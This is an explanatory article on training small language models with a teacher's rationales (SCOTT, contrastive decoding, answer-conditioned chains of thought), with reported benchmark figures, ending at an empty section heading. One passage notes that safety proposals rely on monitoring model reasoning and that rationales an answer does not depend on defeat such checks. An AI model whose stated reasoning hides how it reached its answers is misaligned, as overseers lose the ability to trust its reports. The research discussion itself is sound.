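# Counterfactual rationale distillation: training small models to answer according to their own reasoning

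## Teaching a small model with a large model's rationales

Counterfactual rationale distillation trains a small language model to give reasons for its answers and to make those answers follow from the reasons. It is a form of knowledge distillation, in which a large model (the teacher) supplies training material for a smaller one (the student). In older forms, the teacher supplied only answers. Here it also supplies rationales, also called chains of thought, which are a few sentences of prose that lead from a question to its answer.

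A student model can learn to write good rationales and give good answers without basing the answers on the rationales. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) tried to prevent this in *SCOTT*. Part of their solution, counterfactual rationale distillation, was to train the student on rationales for wrong answers as well as right ones, and to have it give whichever answer the rationale supported.

### One question, from teacher to student

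StrategyQA is a set of 2,780 yes/no questions that Geva, Khashabi and colleagues collected from crowd workers in *Did Aristotle Use a Laptop?* (2021). The steps needed to answer them are mostly implicit. One question is "Would someone with back pain enjoy picking strawberries?", and the dataset's answer is no. The question doesn't mention that strawberries grow close to the ground or that picking them means bending down.

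Wang and colleagues used GPT-NeoX, a model with 20 billion parameters, as the teacher. Its prompt contained a few worked examples, each with a question, the correct answer and a rationale written by a person, followed by the strawberry question and its correct answer. The teacher then had to write the missing rationale. A usable one would point out that picking strawberries takes hours of bending, which is hard on a bad back. Repeating this for every training question gave the researchers a rationale to go with each question and answer. They then trained the student, a T5 model with three billion parameters, to take the question as input and produce the rationale followed by the answer. At test time, the student gets a new question and writes both the rationale and the answer without the teacher.

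Showing the teacher the answer in advance is optional. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase, 2026) describes the general procedure as having the teacher produce its own rationale and answer, then keeping only the samples where the answer is right. The student is trained the same way whether or not the teacher saw the answer first.

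That training minimises one quantity. Write $q$ for the question and $t_1, \dots, t_n$ for the tokens (words or pieces of words) of the rationale followed by those of the answer. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P(t_i \mid q, t_{<i}),$$

where $t_{<i}$ stands for all the tokens before the $i$-th. The loss is small when the student gives high probability to each token of the teacher's text, given the question and the text so far. With $r$ for the rationale and $a$ for the answer, the sum splits in two:

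$$\mathcal{L} = -\log P(r \mid q) - \log P(a \mid q, r).$$

During training, the text so far always comes from the teacher, even where the student would have written something else. This is called teacher forcing. Researchers can also use it after training, by placing any rationale in the student's output as if the student had written it and seeing which answer comes next.

The formula gives the answer no special weight. The average rationale was 36.3 tokens long in the training data for *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation* (Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace, 2024), while an answer can be a single letter. Most of the terms in the sum are therefore for tokens in the teacher's rationale.

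*Symbolic Chain-of-Thought Distillation* (2023) reports that small models trained on a large model's rationales did significantly better on three commonsense tests than models trained without rationales. The benefit is less certain with recent students. Kajitsuka and colleagues compared Qwen2.5 students, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, with the same models before distillation. Most configurations got worse at mathematics, but most improved on 15 reasoning tasks chosen because the teachers far outscored the students.

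### Before the answer, after it, or apart from it

The rationale need not come first. Researchers have tried three arrangements, which differ in what the student computes when it answers:

| Design | What the student computes | Can the written rationale affect the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Rationale before answer | $P(r \mid q)$, then $P(a \mid q, r)$ | Yes |
| Rationale after answer | $P(a \mid q)$, then $P(r \mid q, a)$ | No |
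| Rationale as a separate task | $P(a \mid q)$ and $P(r \mid q)$, in separate runs | No |

A language model of this kind writes from left to right, so each token can depend only on the tokens before it. If the answer comes before the rationale, deleting the rationale would not change the answer. *Distilling Step-by-Step!* (Hsieh, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced the separate-task design, in which a marker before each question indicates whether the student should produce a label or a rationale. Training minimises $\mathcal{L}_{\text{label}} + \lambda \mathcal{L}_{\text{rationale}}$, where $\lambda$ sets the weight of the rationale task. Training on rationales changes the student's parameters and so can improve its answers in general, but when the student answers the strawberry question, neither its input nor its output contains a rationale.

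Students trained to write the rationale before the answer tend to be less accurate than students trained on rationales in other ways. With a 220-million-parameter student on ANLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, Hsieh and colleagues measured 43.6% accuracy when training on labels alone, 43.5% with the rationale and label in a single sequence, and 49.6% with the two as separate tasks. Wadhwa and colleagues trained three students on three question-answering datasets, and putting the rationale after the answer gave the highest accuracy in all nine comparisons. GPT-2 scored 63.1% on CommonsenseQA without rationales, 67.2% with the rationale first, and 70.9% with it last.

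Then they shuffled the words of the training rationales. With the rationale last, GPT-2's accuracy on CommonsenseQA barely changed (69.6%), so any gain from those rationales did not come from learning to follow an argument. With the rationale first, accuracy fell to 34.6%. This drop is weak evidence that a rationale-first student relies on its reasoning. Another student, Gemma-2B, fell to 20.5% on QuaRel, where each question has two options and guessing would give about 50%. A score that low suggests that many outputs contained no usable answer.

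Shi, Bian and colleagues (2025) later got results even less favourable to rationales in *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding*, which used Chinese tasks such as stance detection and topic classification. Their seven-billion-parameter student averaged 88.5% when trained on labels alone, 84.4% with the rationale after the label and 80.0% with the rationale before it. Only a version of the separate-task design consistently beat labels alone, but only slightly (88.8% at this size). It averaged the loss over labels and over rationales separately, so that long rationales would not outweigh short labels. The answer in tasks like these often depends on one key phrase in the input, so a rationale has less to add than in StrategyQA.

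Accuracy alone gives little reason to have a small student model write its rationale before its answer. Wang and colleagues chose that order because the rationale does not influence the answer in the other two designs.

People want the rationale to influence the answer for two reasons. The first is so that they can check how the model reached its answer. A doctor may read a medical model's reasoning before trusting its conclusion, and some safety proposals rely on monitoring a model's reasoning for signs of unsafe behaviour. If the answer didn't come from the rationale, reading the rationale doesn't show how the model reached it. The second is so that they can correct mistakes. If the student writes that strawberries grow at shoulder height and answers yes, a user could replace the false sentence, let the student continue from the corrected text, and expect the answer to change to no. This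 works only if the answer depends on the rationale.

### Two routes to the answer

Having the student write the rationale before the answer lets the question influence the answer through the rationale. The question can also influence the answer directly, because it is still in the student's input when the student writes the answer. The factor $P(a \mid q, r)$ therefore conditions the answer $a$ on both the question $q$ and the rationale $r$. *Unveiling and Causalizing CoT* (2025) writes the probability of an answer after chain-of-thought reasoning in the same way.

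Ordinary training does not favour a student that reads the answer off the rationale over one that reads it off the question. Each training question comes with its correct answer and with rationales for that answer, never with a rationale for a different one. If both students give the correct answer equal probability, their loss on the answer is identical. *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?* (2024) states more generally that different causal structures can produce the same observations, and that interventions can tell them apart.

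In *Correlation or Causation*, Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025) replaced a model's reasoning with random reasoning and, separately, added a false hint to the instructions ("I think the answer is...", followed by a wrong answer). If only the random reasoning lowered accuracy significantly, they classed the case as a causal chain. If only the hint did, they classed it as a common cause, meaning that the reasoning only explains an answer the model reached in another way. They called the case full connection if both lowered accuracy, and isolation if neither did. Isolation looks like recall of a memorised answer.

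Three models distilled from the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, each fitted the causal chain on three of six datasets. An instruction-tuned model without that distillation also fitted it on three. A case can count as a chain even when the model's answers depend only modestly on its reasoning. On one logic dataset, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 70.8% with its own reasoning to 62.6% with random reasoning, and Fu and colleagues classed this as a chain because the drop was statistically significant.

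Three desirable properties of a rationale are easy to confuse. Say the student writes that picking strawberries means hours of bending, that bending hurts a bad back, and that the answer is no. The rationale is *plausible*, since a reader would find it convincing, and *consistent* with the answer, since it supports "no". But the answer may not *depend* on it. To find out, a researcher could use teacher forcing to insert a rationale about a farm that grows strawberries on waist-high tables and gives every picker a padded chair. If the student now answers yes, the answer depended on the rationale. If it still answers no, the words "back pain" and "enjoy" in the question may have been enough to produce that answer.

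An answer can also depend on an absurd rationale, such as one that puts strawberries at the top of tall trees. Putting the answer before the rationale does not guarantee that the two are consistent. *Few Shot Rationale Generation using Self-Training with Dual Teachers* (2023) gives an example of a model that wrote the same explanation for the labels "neutral" and "contradiction". The literature uses "faithfulness" to mean consistency, dependence and other things, so readers cannot tell from the word alone what a study measured.

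Distillation can improve a student's answers while adding factual errors to its reasoning. Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning*, distilled an eight-billion-parameter student on medical exam questions. Its accuracy rose from 74.7% to 84.4%, but the share of reasoning steps with a factual error, according to a judge model, also rose, from 30.6% to 50.3%. Other judge models gave different rates but also found an increase, as did a clinical expert who checked 150 steps without knowing which model had written them (27.4% before distillation, 40.7% after). The audit tested whether each step was correct, not whether the answer depended on it. A false step that doesn't affect the answer can still mislead a doctor who reads it.

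Those accuracy figures come from sampling 64 answers per question and taking the most common one, a procedure called self-consistency. In SCOTT, short for "Self-Consistent Chain-of-Thought Distillation", "self-consistent" means that a single rationale agrees with the answer after it, and no vote is involved. In *MCC-KD*, Chen, Wu and colleagues train a student for a third kind of consistency, in which several different rationales for one question lead to similar predictions.

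### Where the link breaks

Wang and colleagues trace the trouble to two sources, one in the teacher's text and one in the student.

The teacher's rationale may not support its answer. When GPT-NeoX chose the most likely token at each step, its rationale for the strawberry question was that the back is part of the body and not a fruit, so someone with back pain would not enjoy picking strawberries. The premises and the conclusion are true, but the premises are irrelevant to the conclusion. In a pilot study, the researchers examined 100 random rationales that GPT-3, an earlier large model, had written for StrategyQA. They found that 42% added no information beyond the question and 37% did not justify the answer. A student trained on such pairs practices writing rationales that don't support its answers.

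The pilot is small and covers only one dataset and a model that has long been surpassed. Stronger teachers may well do better. In the audit by Jiang and colleagues, the clinical expert found factual errors in only 2.4% of the steps written by their teacher, a DeepSeek-V3 model, although an accurate step can still fail to support the answer.

Even with a better teacher, the student could still predict the answer from patterns in the question and ignore the rationale. Geva and colleagues tried to keep such patterns out of StrategyQA. They rejected any question that at least four of five pre-trained models answered correctly, or that all three models in a second group did, and they kept retraining the second group on the questions collected so far. Even so, a model that saw only the question scored 63.6%, compared with 53.9% for always giving the more common answer. Some of that gap may reflect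 real knowledge, since they had first trained the model on other question-answering data. But whether the student guesses from the wording or already knows the fact, it can answer without using the rationale it writes.

SCOTT addresses both problems. The teacher generates rationales with contrastive decoding, which favours words that become more likely once the teacher sees the correct answer. The student's training includes rationales for wrong answers, where answering from the question alone doesn't produce the target answer. Wang and colleagues evaluated the result mainly with leakage-adjusted simulatability (LAS), a score for how much a rationale helps a separate model predict the student's answer.

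## How contrastive decoding ties the teacher's rationale to the answer

GPT-NeoX was given the correct answer to the strawberry question in its prompt, but still wrote that the back is not a fruit. A language model picks each token because it is probable given the text so far, and many tokens are probable whatever the answer is. For example, "The back is a part of the body" is a natural way to begin an explanation about backs, whether the answer is yes or no.

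That rationale came from greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token. Contrastive decoding scores each token by comparing two runs of the teacher.

### Two runs of one model

Wang and colleagues run the teacher twice for every token of the rationale. Both prompts contain the same worked examples, question and rationale so far, but the first gives the correct answer ("no" for the strawberries), while the second leaves the answer blank or gives a wrong one.

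Write $p$ for the worked examples, $q$ for the question, $a^*$ for the correct answer, $a'$ for its replacement and $t_{<i}$ for the rationale so far. The "plausibility growth" of a candidate token $t_i$ is the log ratio of its two probabilities:

$$G(t_i \mid a^*) = \log \frac{P(t_i \mid p, q, a^*, t_{<i})}{P(t_i \mid p, q, a', t_{<i})}.$$

Growth is zero if the token is equally probable in both runs and negative if the token fits the replacement better. The teacher's next token is the one with the highest sum of ordinary log probability and growth:

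$$t_i^* = \arg\max_{t_i} \big[\log P(t_i \mid p, q, a^*, t_{<i}) + G(t_i \mid a^*)\big].$$

The chosen token goes into both prompts, and the teacher runs once on each to find the next token. The log probability with the correct answer appears in both terms of the score, so the score equals twice that log probability minus the log probability with the replacement answer.

Suppose the rationale so far is "Picking strawberries involves", and the teacher is choosing between "walking" (token A) and "bending" (token B). The probabilities in this example are invented.

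| Token | Probability given "no" | Probability given "yes" | Log probability given "no" | Growth | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: "walking" | 0.30 | 0.28 | −1.204 | 0.069 | −1.135 |
| B: "bending" | 0.15 | 0.02 | −1.897 | 2.015 | 0.118 |

Greedy decoding picks "walking", which is twice as probable as "bending". Contrastive decoding picks "bending", because someone explaining why a person with back pain *would* enjoy the work is unlikely to mention bending. To overcome its lower probability, "bending" needs a ratio more than twice that of "walking", and its ratio is 7.5, compared with 1.07 for "walking". This one word can change the whole rationale, since everything the teacher writes next has to follow from it.

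The growth of a whole rationale $r$ is the sum over its tokens. By Bayes' rule, and leaving out the worked examples, that sum is

$$\log \frac{P(r \mid q, a^*)}{P(r \mid q, a')} = \log \frac{P(a^* \mid q, r)}{P(a' \mid q, r)} - \log \frac{P(a^* \mid q)}{P(a' \mid q)}.$$

The right-hand side measures how much the rationale shifts the odds from the wrong answer towards the correct one. This is a reasonable definition of support, and it explains why a ratio of token probabilities might capture it. But the equation assumes that all these probabilities come from one coherent joint distribution. Nguyen, Liu and colleagues (2026) discuss a closely related identity in *Privileged Likelihood is not Automatically Value*, and warn that this assumption need not hold for two pieces of free text placed in a prompt. The texts may also differ in length or formatting, which will affect the ratio too.

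### A blank answer or a wrong one

If the second run uses a blank answer, it shows what the teacher would tend to write about the question without an answer, and the score penalises those generic tokens. If it uses a wrong answer, the score also penalises tokens that would support the wrong answer just as well.

For yes/no and true/false questions, Wang and colleagues flip the answer. For multiple-choice questions, they draw one wrong option at random, so the result depends on which option they draw. For example, if a question asks where to keep milk and the correct answer is "fridge", the word "cool" should have high growth against "cupboard" but little against "cellar", which is also cool. Against "cellar", the teacher has to generate a detail that distinguishes a fridge from a cellar.

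On the strawberry question, the blank-answer version produced the rationale that manual labour can cause back pain. The wrong-answer version produced the rationale that the spine supports the body and that someone with back pain would not be able to pick strawberries. Both are more relevant than the greedy rationale, though neither mentions bending down.

### What SCOTT changed

*Contrastive Decoding* (Li, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method for open-ended writing, such as continuing a news article or a story. It subtracts the log probabilities of a small "amateur" model from those of a large "expert" (in one pairing, 125 million and 13 billion parameters). Large models sometimes repeat themselves or drift off topic, and small ones do so more, so the subtraction penalises these errors. Human raters preferred the result for coherence 2.6 times as often as text from nucleus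 sampling, a standard method that draws at random from the most probable tokens.

SCOTT uses one model with two prompts, so the contrast is between two answers and the size of the model plays no part. Li and colleagues had already noted that one model could fill both roles if the amateur saw less of the context. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, built a method on that idea to make models rely on a document in the prompt. Their score is

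$$(1+\alpha)\log P(\text{token with document}) - \alpha \log P(\text{token without it}),$$

up to a constant that doesn't affect the ranking. With $\alpha = 1$ and the answer in place of the document, this is SCOTT's blank-answer score.

SCOTT also handles nonsensical tokens differently. A ratio can be huge even when both probabilities are tiny. In one example from Li and colleagues, the token "NetMessage" had a probability of $3 \times 10^{-9}$ under the expert and $8 \times 10^{-14}$ under the amateur, giving it a log ratio of 10.6, higher than that of any sensible continuation. They therefore discarded every token less than a tenth as probable as the expert's most probable token. SCOTT's formula has no cut-off, but it adds the token's ordinary log probability to the log ratio, which would lower the score for "NetMessage" to about −9.

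This protection is weaker than a cut-off. The cut-off would have removed a token with a probability of 0.001 given the correct answer and 0.0000001 given the wrong one, but without it the token would score 2.3, higher than both "walking" and "bending".

The weight on the contrast also affects accuracy. O'Brien and Lewis (2023), in *Contrastive Decoding Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested expert-amateur pairs at different weights on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. A weight of 1 corresponds to SCOTT's formula. Their largest expert, with 65 billion parameters, solved 51.0% of the problems with no contrast, 56.8% at a weight of 0.5 and 44.6% at a weight of 1. The three smaller experts improved on no contrast at a weight of 1, but improved more at 0.5. Shi, Han and colleagues found that 0.5 worked well in general and that higher values helped when the document contradicted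 what the model had learned in training.

SCOTT's best weight could differ from O'Brien and Lewis's, because they contrasted two models that had to work out the answer, whereas SCOTT uses a single teacher that is given it. When they contrasted the 65-billion-parameter model with itself, using incorrect worked examples in the second prompt, accuracy rose only from 51.0% to 52.0%. The model was still fairly competent with the bad examples, so there was little to subtract. Replacing "no" with "yes" changes the answer the model has to explain, which may produce a sharper contrast.

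Contrastive decoding has since spread widely. A survey by Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Tokens*, lists versions that contrast a network's later layers with its earlier ones, or an image with a distorted copy. Most of these methods aim to improve the text a user reads, but SCOTT uses the text to train another model. *Contrastive Decoding for Synthetic Data Generation in Low-Resource Language Modeling* (2025) does the same, training 100-million-parameter models from scratch on a mixture of 70% original and 30% synthetic text. Synthetic text from contrastive decoding helped most on tasks that need more reasoning, such as tracking objects through a story, while text from ordinary sampling helped more with grammar. The study contrasted a stronger model with a weaker one, so its results support SCOTT's general approach more than the particular way SCOTT uses answers.

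### Do the rationales support the answers better?

Wang and colleagues tested the teacher on StrategyQA and three other question-answering datasets: CommonsenseQA, with five options per question; QASC, with eight options and questions that require combining facts; and CREAK, which asks whether claims about people, places and things are true. They compared rationales from greedy decoding, the two versions of contrastive decoding, and people.

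The automatic measure was LAS, except that the separate model predicted the correct answer instead of the student's. On all four datasets, both contrastive versions scored higher than the human-written rationales, and greedy decoding scored lowest. Contrasting with a wrong answer worked better than contrasting with a blank.

Contrastive decoding's strong result on this measure is unsurprising. The decoding rule favours words that distinguish the correct answer from another, and the measure gives high scores to text from which a model can guess the correct answer. A rationale that only stated the answer could do well on both. This may also partly explain why the human-written rationales scored lower, since nobody had selected their words for how well they predicted the answer.

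Human ratings are a more independent check. Three annotators judged 100 StrategyQA rationales produced by the different decoding methods. The table gives the share that passed each test.

| Teacher's decoding method | Grammatical | Adds new information | Supports the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0.99 | 0.65 | 0.48 |
| Contrast with a blank answer | 0.97 | 0.77 | 0.58 |
| Contrast with a wrong answer | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.63 |

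The methods rank in the same order as in the automatic results. But the sample is small, and the annotators often disagreed (Fleiss' kappa was 0.26, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Even with 100 separate rationales per method, the difference in support between the two contrastive versions (0.58 and 0.63) could easily be noise. The difference between greedy decoding and the wrong-answer version (0.48 and 0.63) is about twice its standard error, if each rationale is treated as one independent judgement. So there is decent evidence that contrastive decoding helped, but these ratings do little to show which version is better.

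The increase in new information fits a finding by O'Brien and Lewis. In 26,000 sampled solutions to maths problems, contrastive decoding copied fewer words from the question than ordinary sampling did. SCOTT should also copy fewer of these words, because they tend to be probable in both runs and so have little growth.

More than a third of the rationales from the better version still failed to support the answer, about the same share as in the pilot study of GPT-3. The two evaluations may have used different standards, though.

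### A rationale can support an answer and be false

The annotators had to judge whether a rationale justified its answer, but not whether it was true, and the contrastive score doesn't check for truth either. For example, the spine rationale claims that people with back pain can't pick strawberries. This supports the answer "no", because people who can't pick strawberries presumably wouldn't enjoy picking them. But many people with back pain can pick strawberries.

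Wang and colleagues published sample rationales that the annotators had rated above the greedy ones. One question is whether the paper of the US Constitution would offend PETA, an animal rights group, and the dataset's answer is yes. The greedy rationale is that the Constitution protects the rights of animals, which is false and would be a reason for PETA to like it. In both contrastive versions, the rationale is that PETA opposes the use of animal products and that the Constitution is "written on animal products". The document is in fact handwritten on parchment, which is animal skin, according to the National Archives' *Fun Facts about the Charters of Freedom* (1999).

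Another question is whether a dozen pickles would be good for easing hypertension (high blood pressure). The answer is no. The wrong-answer version's rationale is that the recommended daily intake of sodium is 2,400 mg and a dozen pickles have about 0.5 g. The second figure is far too low. HealthLink BC, a Canadian health information service, lists 299 mg of sodium for one small dill pickle, or about 3.6 g for a dozen. The false figure also ruins the argument, because 0.5 g is only about a fifth of the recommended daily intake. The true figure would have supported the answer well.

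The pickle rationale has the form of a good argument. It brings up sodium, which is the right topic, and compares an amount with a limit. The word "sodium" should become more probable when the teacher has to explain why pickles are *bad* for blood pressure. But the teacher can't infer how much sodium a pickle contains from the answer "no", so the contrast can do little to correct the number.

Contrastive decoding may even make some facts less accurate. O'Brien and Lewis found that contrasting an expert model with an amateur one slightly reduced accuracy on two tests of factual recall, from 72.2% to 69.9% on TriviaQA and from 60.0% to 57.8% on OpenBookQA. Neither test used written reasoning, and SCOTT uses a different kind of contrast, so these results are only a reason for caution.

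Experiments with false documents show more directly that contrastive decoding can strengthen the prompt's influence whether or not the prompt is true. Shi, Han and colleagues wanted models to follow the text they were given. They used NQ-Swap, a dataset in which the correct name in each question's document is replaced with a random one, and a model passes if it answers with the replacement name. A GPT-Neo model with 20 billion parameters did so 16.1% of the time with regular decoding and 36.8% with contrastive decoding. By the same logic, if a training question in SCOTT had the wrong label, contrastive decoding would help the teacher argue for that label. Wang and colleagues use this effect to produce counterfactual rationales, by giving the teacher a wrong answer as if it were correct and applying the same decoding rule.

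Nguyen and colleagues tested whether a similar log ratio could distinguish good reasoning from bad. They used it to score solutions that a model had already written, rather than to choose tokens, hoping to use the scores as a training signal. On problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, they compared each token's probability given a helpful explanation with its probability given a plausible but incorrect one. A randomly chosen correct solution scored higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one 50.5% of the time, which is about chance. On biology questions, with a different model and the correct answer itself as the hint, the figure was between 81.3% and 92.4%.

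The biology setting is closer to SCOTT because its hint is an answer. The high figures there are encouraging, but they have a fairly mundane explanation. Seeing the correct answer should make text that reaches it more probable, so the score can separate correct solutions from incorrect ones without judging the steps in between.

### Computing cost and access

SCOTT's teacher needs one more forward pass (run of the network) per token than greedy decoding. *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025) reports that the document method, which also runs one model twice, doubles the computation of regular generation. A small amateur model adds much less. O'Brien and Lewis estimated that adding a 1.5-billion-parameter amateur to their 65-billion-parameter expert increased computation by only 3.25%. But a small amateur wouldn't suit SCOTT, which needs to identify the tokens that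 the answer makes more likely, rather than those that a larger model makes more likely. SCOTT needs the extra computation only while researchers are preparing the training data.

Access to probabilities can be a bigger obstacle. At each step, the procedure needs the probabilities of the candidate tokens under both prompts, and it must then add the chosen token to both. Wang and colleagues chose GPT-NeoX because they could download it, run it themselves and read those probabilities. Companies that sell access to closed models often withhold them, which rules out many of the strongest teachers. Researchers can still ask such a model to explain a given answer, but they must rely on the prompt, or on filtering the results, to keep the explanation on topic.

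## What students learn from rationales written toward a known answer

SCOTT's teacher is always given the answer it has to justify. Pipelines that keep only samples with correct answers may also reveal the answer on hard problems, where no sample is correct, and ask the model for reasoning that leads to it. The new rationale then passes the filter because the model was given the answer.

### The same problems with and without the answer

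Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*, tested whether rationales written toward a known answer are good training material. They used Qwen3-8B, a model with eight billion parameters, both to generate the rationales and as the student. The model solved mathematics problems under two prompts. One contained only the problem, and the other also included the correct answer and an instruction to write reasoning that reaches it. They kept only rationales with the correct final answer, and only the 935 problems that had such a rationale under both prompts. They trained a separate student on each set of rationales, with the same settings.

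| Test | Answer-blind student | Answer-conditioned student | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school problems) | 95.4 | 90.5 | 4.9 |
| MATH-500 (competition problems) | 95.1 | 78.9 | 16.2 |
| Minerva (graduate-level science and engineering) | 48.7 | 38.5 | 10.2 |
| AIME 2024–2025 (olympiad-level problems) | 71.7 | 44.4 | 27.2 |

Each score is the average percentage over three training runs, and the gaps are differences between unrounded scores. Qwen3-8B scored 95.2% on MATH-500 before this training, so the answer-blind student stayed at that level and the answer-conditioned student got worse. The two students scored the same on the easiest of the test's five difficulty levels, but the gap was 21.4 points on the fourth.

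The answer-conditioned rationales were shorter, with a median of about 18,000 characters compared with 25,000 for the answer-blind ones. To test whether length explained the damage, Lee and colleagues cut each longer answer-blind rationale to the length of its counterpart, kept the correct answer at the end, and trained another student. That student scored 95.0%, so length was not the cause.

Some of the lost accuracy came from the student failing to finish. It gave no usable answer on 7.4% of the MATH-500 problems, versus 0.4% for the answer-blind student. But on problems where both students gave an answer, it was still 9.5 points less accurate. It also wrote about 29% more text than the answer-blind student, even though it trained on shorter rationales.

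### Stating the answer before working it out

Suppose the problem is to count the positive divisors of 60. A model that hasn't been given the answer might factorise 60 into 2² × 3 × 5, multiply 3 × 2 × 2 and get 12. A model that has been given the answer might begin with "The answer should be 12" and then fit the factorisation to it. Both rationales are correct, but a student that learns to open with "The answer should be..." has to write a number before doing the work needed to find it.

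Lee and colleagues measured this habit with the answer-first rate, the share of rationales that state the correct answer within the first 20% of the reasoning. For a set $C$ of rationales,

$$\text{AFR}(C) = \frac{1}{|C|} \sum_{c \in C} \mathbf{1}[\text{pos}(c) < 0.2],$$

where $\text{pos}(c)$ is the position of the answer's first mention, from 0 at the start of the rationale to 1 at the end, and $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if not. The rate was 26.6% for the answer-blind rationales and 47.4% for the answer-conditioned ones. It isn't zero for the answer-blind set, presumably because a model can guess well or mention the right number by coincidence.

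The students picked up the habit of stating the answer early. On MATH-500, where neither student saw an answer, the answer-blind student stated its own final answer early 36.5% of the time and the answer-conditioned student 48.7%. The gap was still 9.4 points on problems that both students and the original model had solved.

Lee and colleagues tested whether the early answers caused the harm by splitting the answer-conditioned rationales into two groups. A student trained on the 438 that stated the answer early scored 64.2%, and one trained on the other 497 scored 86.2%. The problems themselves did not cause this difference, because students trained on answer-blind rationales for the same two sets of problems scored 94.0% and 94.8%. The difference was smaller but still large in two repeat runs (13.2 and 18.0 points).

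The researchers then deleted the line where the answer first appeared from each early-answer rationale. This removed about 1.4% of the text and raised the student's score from 64.2% to 88.8%, so stating the answer early accounts for most of the harm. Even so, neither the edited rationales nor the late-answer ones worked as well as answer-blind rationales.

Seeing the answer did much less harm when the prompt didn't ask the model to argue toward it. When the prompt included the answer but told the model to derive it from scratch and reveal it only at the end, the answer-first rate fell to 36.0% and the student scored 90.7%. Lee and colleagues describe this as recovering about two-thirds of the loss, though based on their scores it is closer to three-quarters. With two more neutral instructions, the student scored 93.7% and 94.3%.

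SCOTT's prompt puts the answer before the rationale, so it looks more like the harmful version. Contrastive decoding might make this worse, since the answer itself should have more plausibility growth than almost any other word. Lee and colleagues used ordinary sampling, so their results don't settle whether it does.

More recent methods try to remove some of the answer's influence. Many use on-policy self-distillation, in which the student writes its own attempt and a copy of the model that can see the solution supplies a target for each token. *Purified OPSD*, covered in the review *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), adds a second teacher that sees the answer but not the problem, and removes its contribution from the training signal. In *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling* (2025), the teacher sees both the problem and the solution, but it is rewarded for explanations that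 a student model can understand.

A teacher that sees the answer has an advantage it can't fully pass on. *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that a 1.7-billion-parameter model recovered from 61% of failed attempts when shown only the final answer, compared with 37% when not shown the answer. The paper also proves that when a teacher's predictions depend on something hidden from the student, the student can't in general match them and can at best learn their average over what the teacher might have seen. Larger models may gain little from such a teacher. *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026) let a teacher that saw the solution choose how a student should continue after an error. Success rose from 57.4% to 63.1% with a 1.7-billion-parameter model but fell from 80.5% to 79.3% with an eight-billion-parameter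 model.

### How far the damage extends

Lee and colleagues repeated the comparison on seven other reasoning models. The penalty ranged from 1.2 to 29.8 points and was larger in models whose answer-first rate rose more when they saw the answer (a correlation of 0.96 across all eight models). Before training Llama-Nemotron-8B, they used this rate to predict that it would lose 17.4 points, and it lost 17.6. The harm also appeared in programming, where the "answer" was a reference solution. On MBPP+, a set of short Python tasks, the answer-blind student had a pass rate of 68.3%, compared with 58.8% for the other student.

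The test closest to SCOTT's set-up, with a large teacher and a smaller student, gave the least stable result. When Qwen3-1.7B learned from Qwen3-8B's rationales, the penalty averaged 6.9 points, but the three runs gave 16.8, −0.2 and 4.0.

A separate experiment supports the same conclusion. In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained a seven-billion-parameter model on 800 of its own correct responses. The model scored 90.9% on MATH-500 after training on responses it had written unaided, but 65.5% after training on responses it had written while looking at a full solution. The guided responses were about a sixth as long, and the researchers did not match the lengths, so this experiment isolates the effect of answer-conditioning less well.

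One proposed explanation for the drop in accuracy is the loss of words such as "wait" and "maybe", which mark points where a model expresses uncertainty and may change course. On a sample of hard problems, the model used about 183 of these words per response without help and about 9 when given a full solution. Penalising the words during reinforcement learning also lowered accuracy, though by less.

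### Multiple-choice questions

Lee and colleagues found no penalty for training on answer-conditioned rationales on two multiple-choice tests. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, the answer-blind student scored 37.6% and the answer-conditioned student 40.2%. On 2,000 questions from MMLU, which covers many academic subjects, they scored 54.8% and 54.0% respectively. Both differences are within the noise. They attribute the result to the test format, since selecting an option needs little derivation.

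That is encouraging for SCOTT, whose four datasets all offer a fixed choice of answers and mostly test commonsense and factual knowledge. But both students had trained only on mathematics, so the result suggests that the damage doesn't spread from mathematics to other subjects. We can't infer from it what happens when a student learns to answer commonsense questions from answer-conditioned rationales about commonsense.

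Wang and colleagues trained students on rationales written toward a known answer, and the students' accuracy was about the same whichever decoding method the teacher used. But the teacher had the correct answer every time, so if this lowered every student's accuracy, the comparison would not have shown it.

Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026) offer some more direct evidence in *One Student, Many Teachers*. They gave a large model multiple-choice biology questions with the correct answers and had it write the reasoning. They used this reasoning to train a small set of extra input values for Qwen3-1.7B, leaving the model itself unchanged. This raised accuracy from 32% to 58%, although the test had only 50 questions and the study had no comparison with reasoning written without the answers.

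Kim and colleagues suggest another reason why the harm might depend on the task. Training on solution-guided reasoning worked well in chemistry, where the dataset had only six main types of problem and the test used the same six. A short, confident routine is enough for such similar questions, but doubt and backtracking become more useful when the problems vary. By this account, SCOTT's students should be fairly safe as long as they face questions like those in their training data.

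Accuracy on multiple-choice questions can also hide bad reasoning, as in the medical audit by Jiang and colleagues. The error rate rose most in steps that proposed or compared diagnoses, from 31.1% to 61.8%. A student can wrongly rule out one disease and still choose the right option.

### Scrambled and shortened rationales

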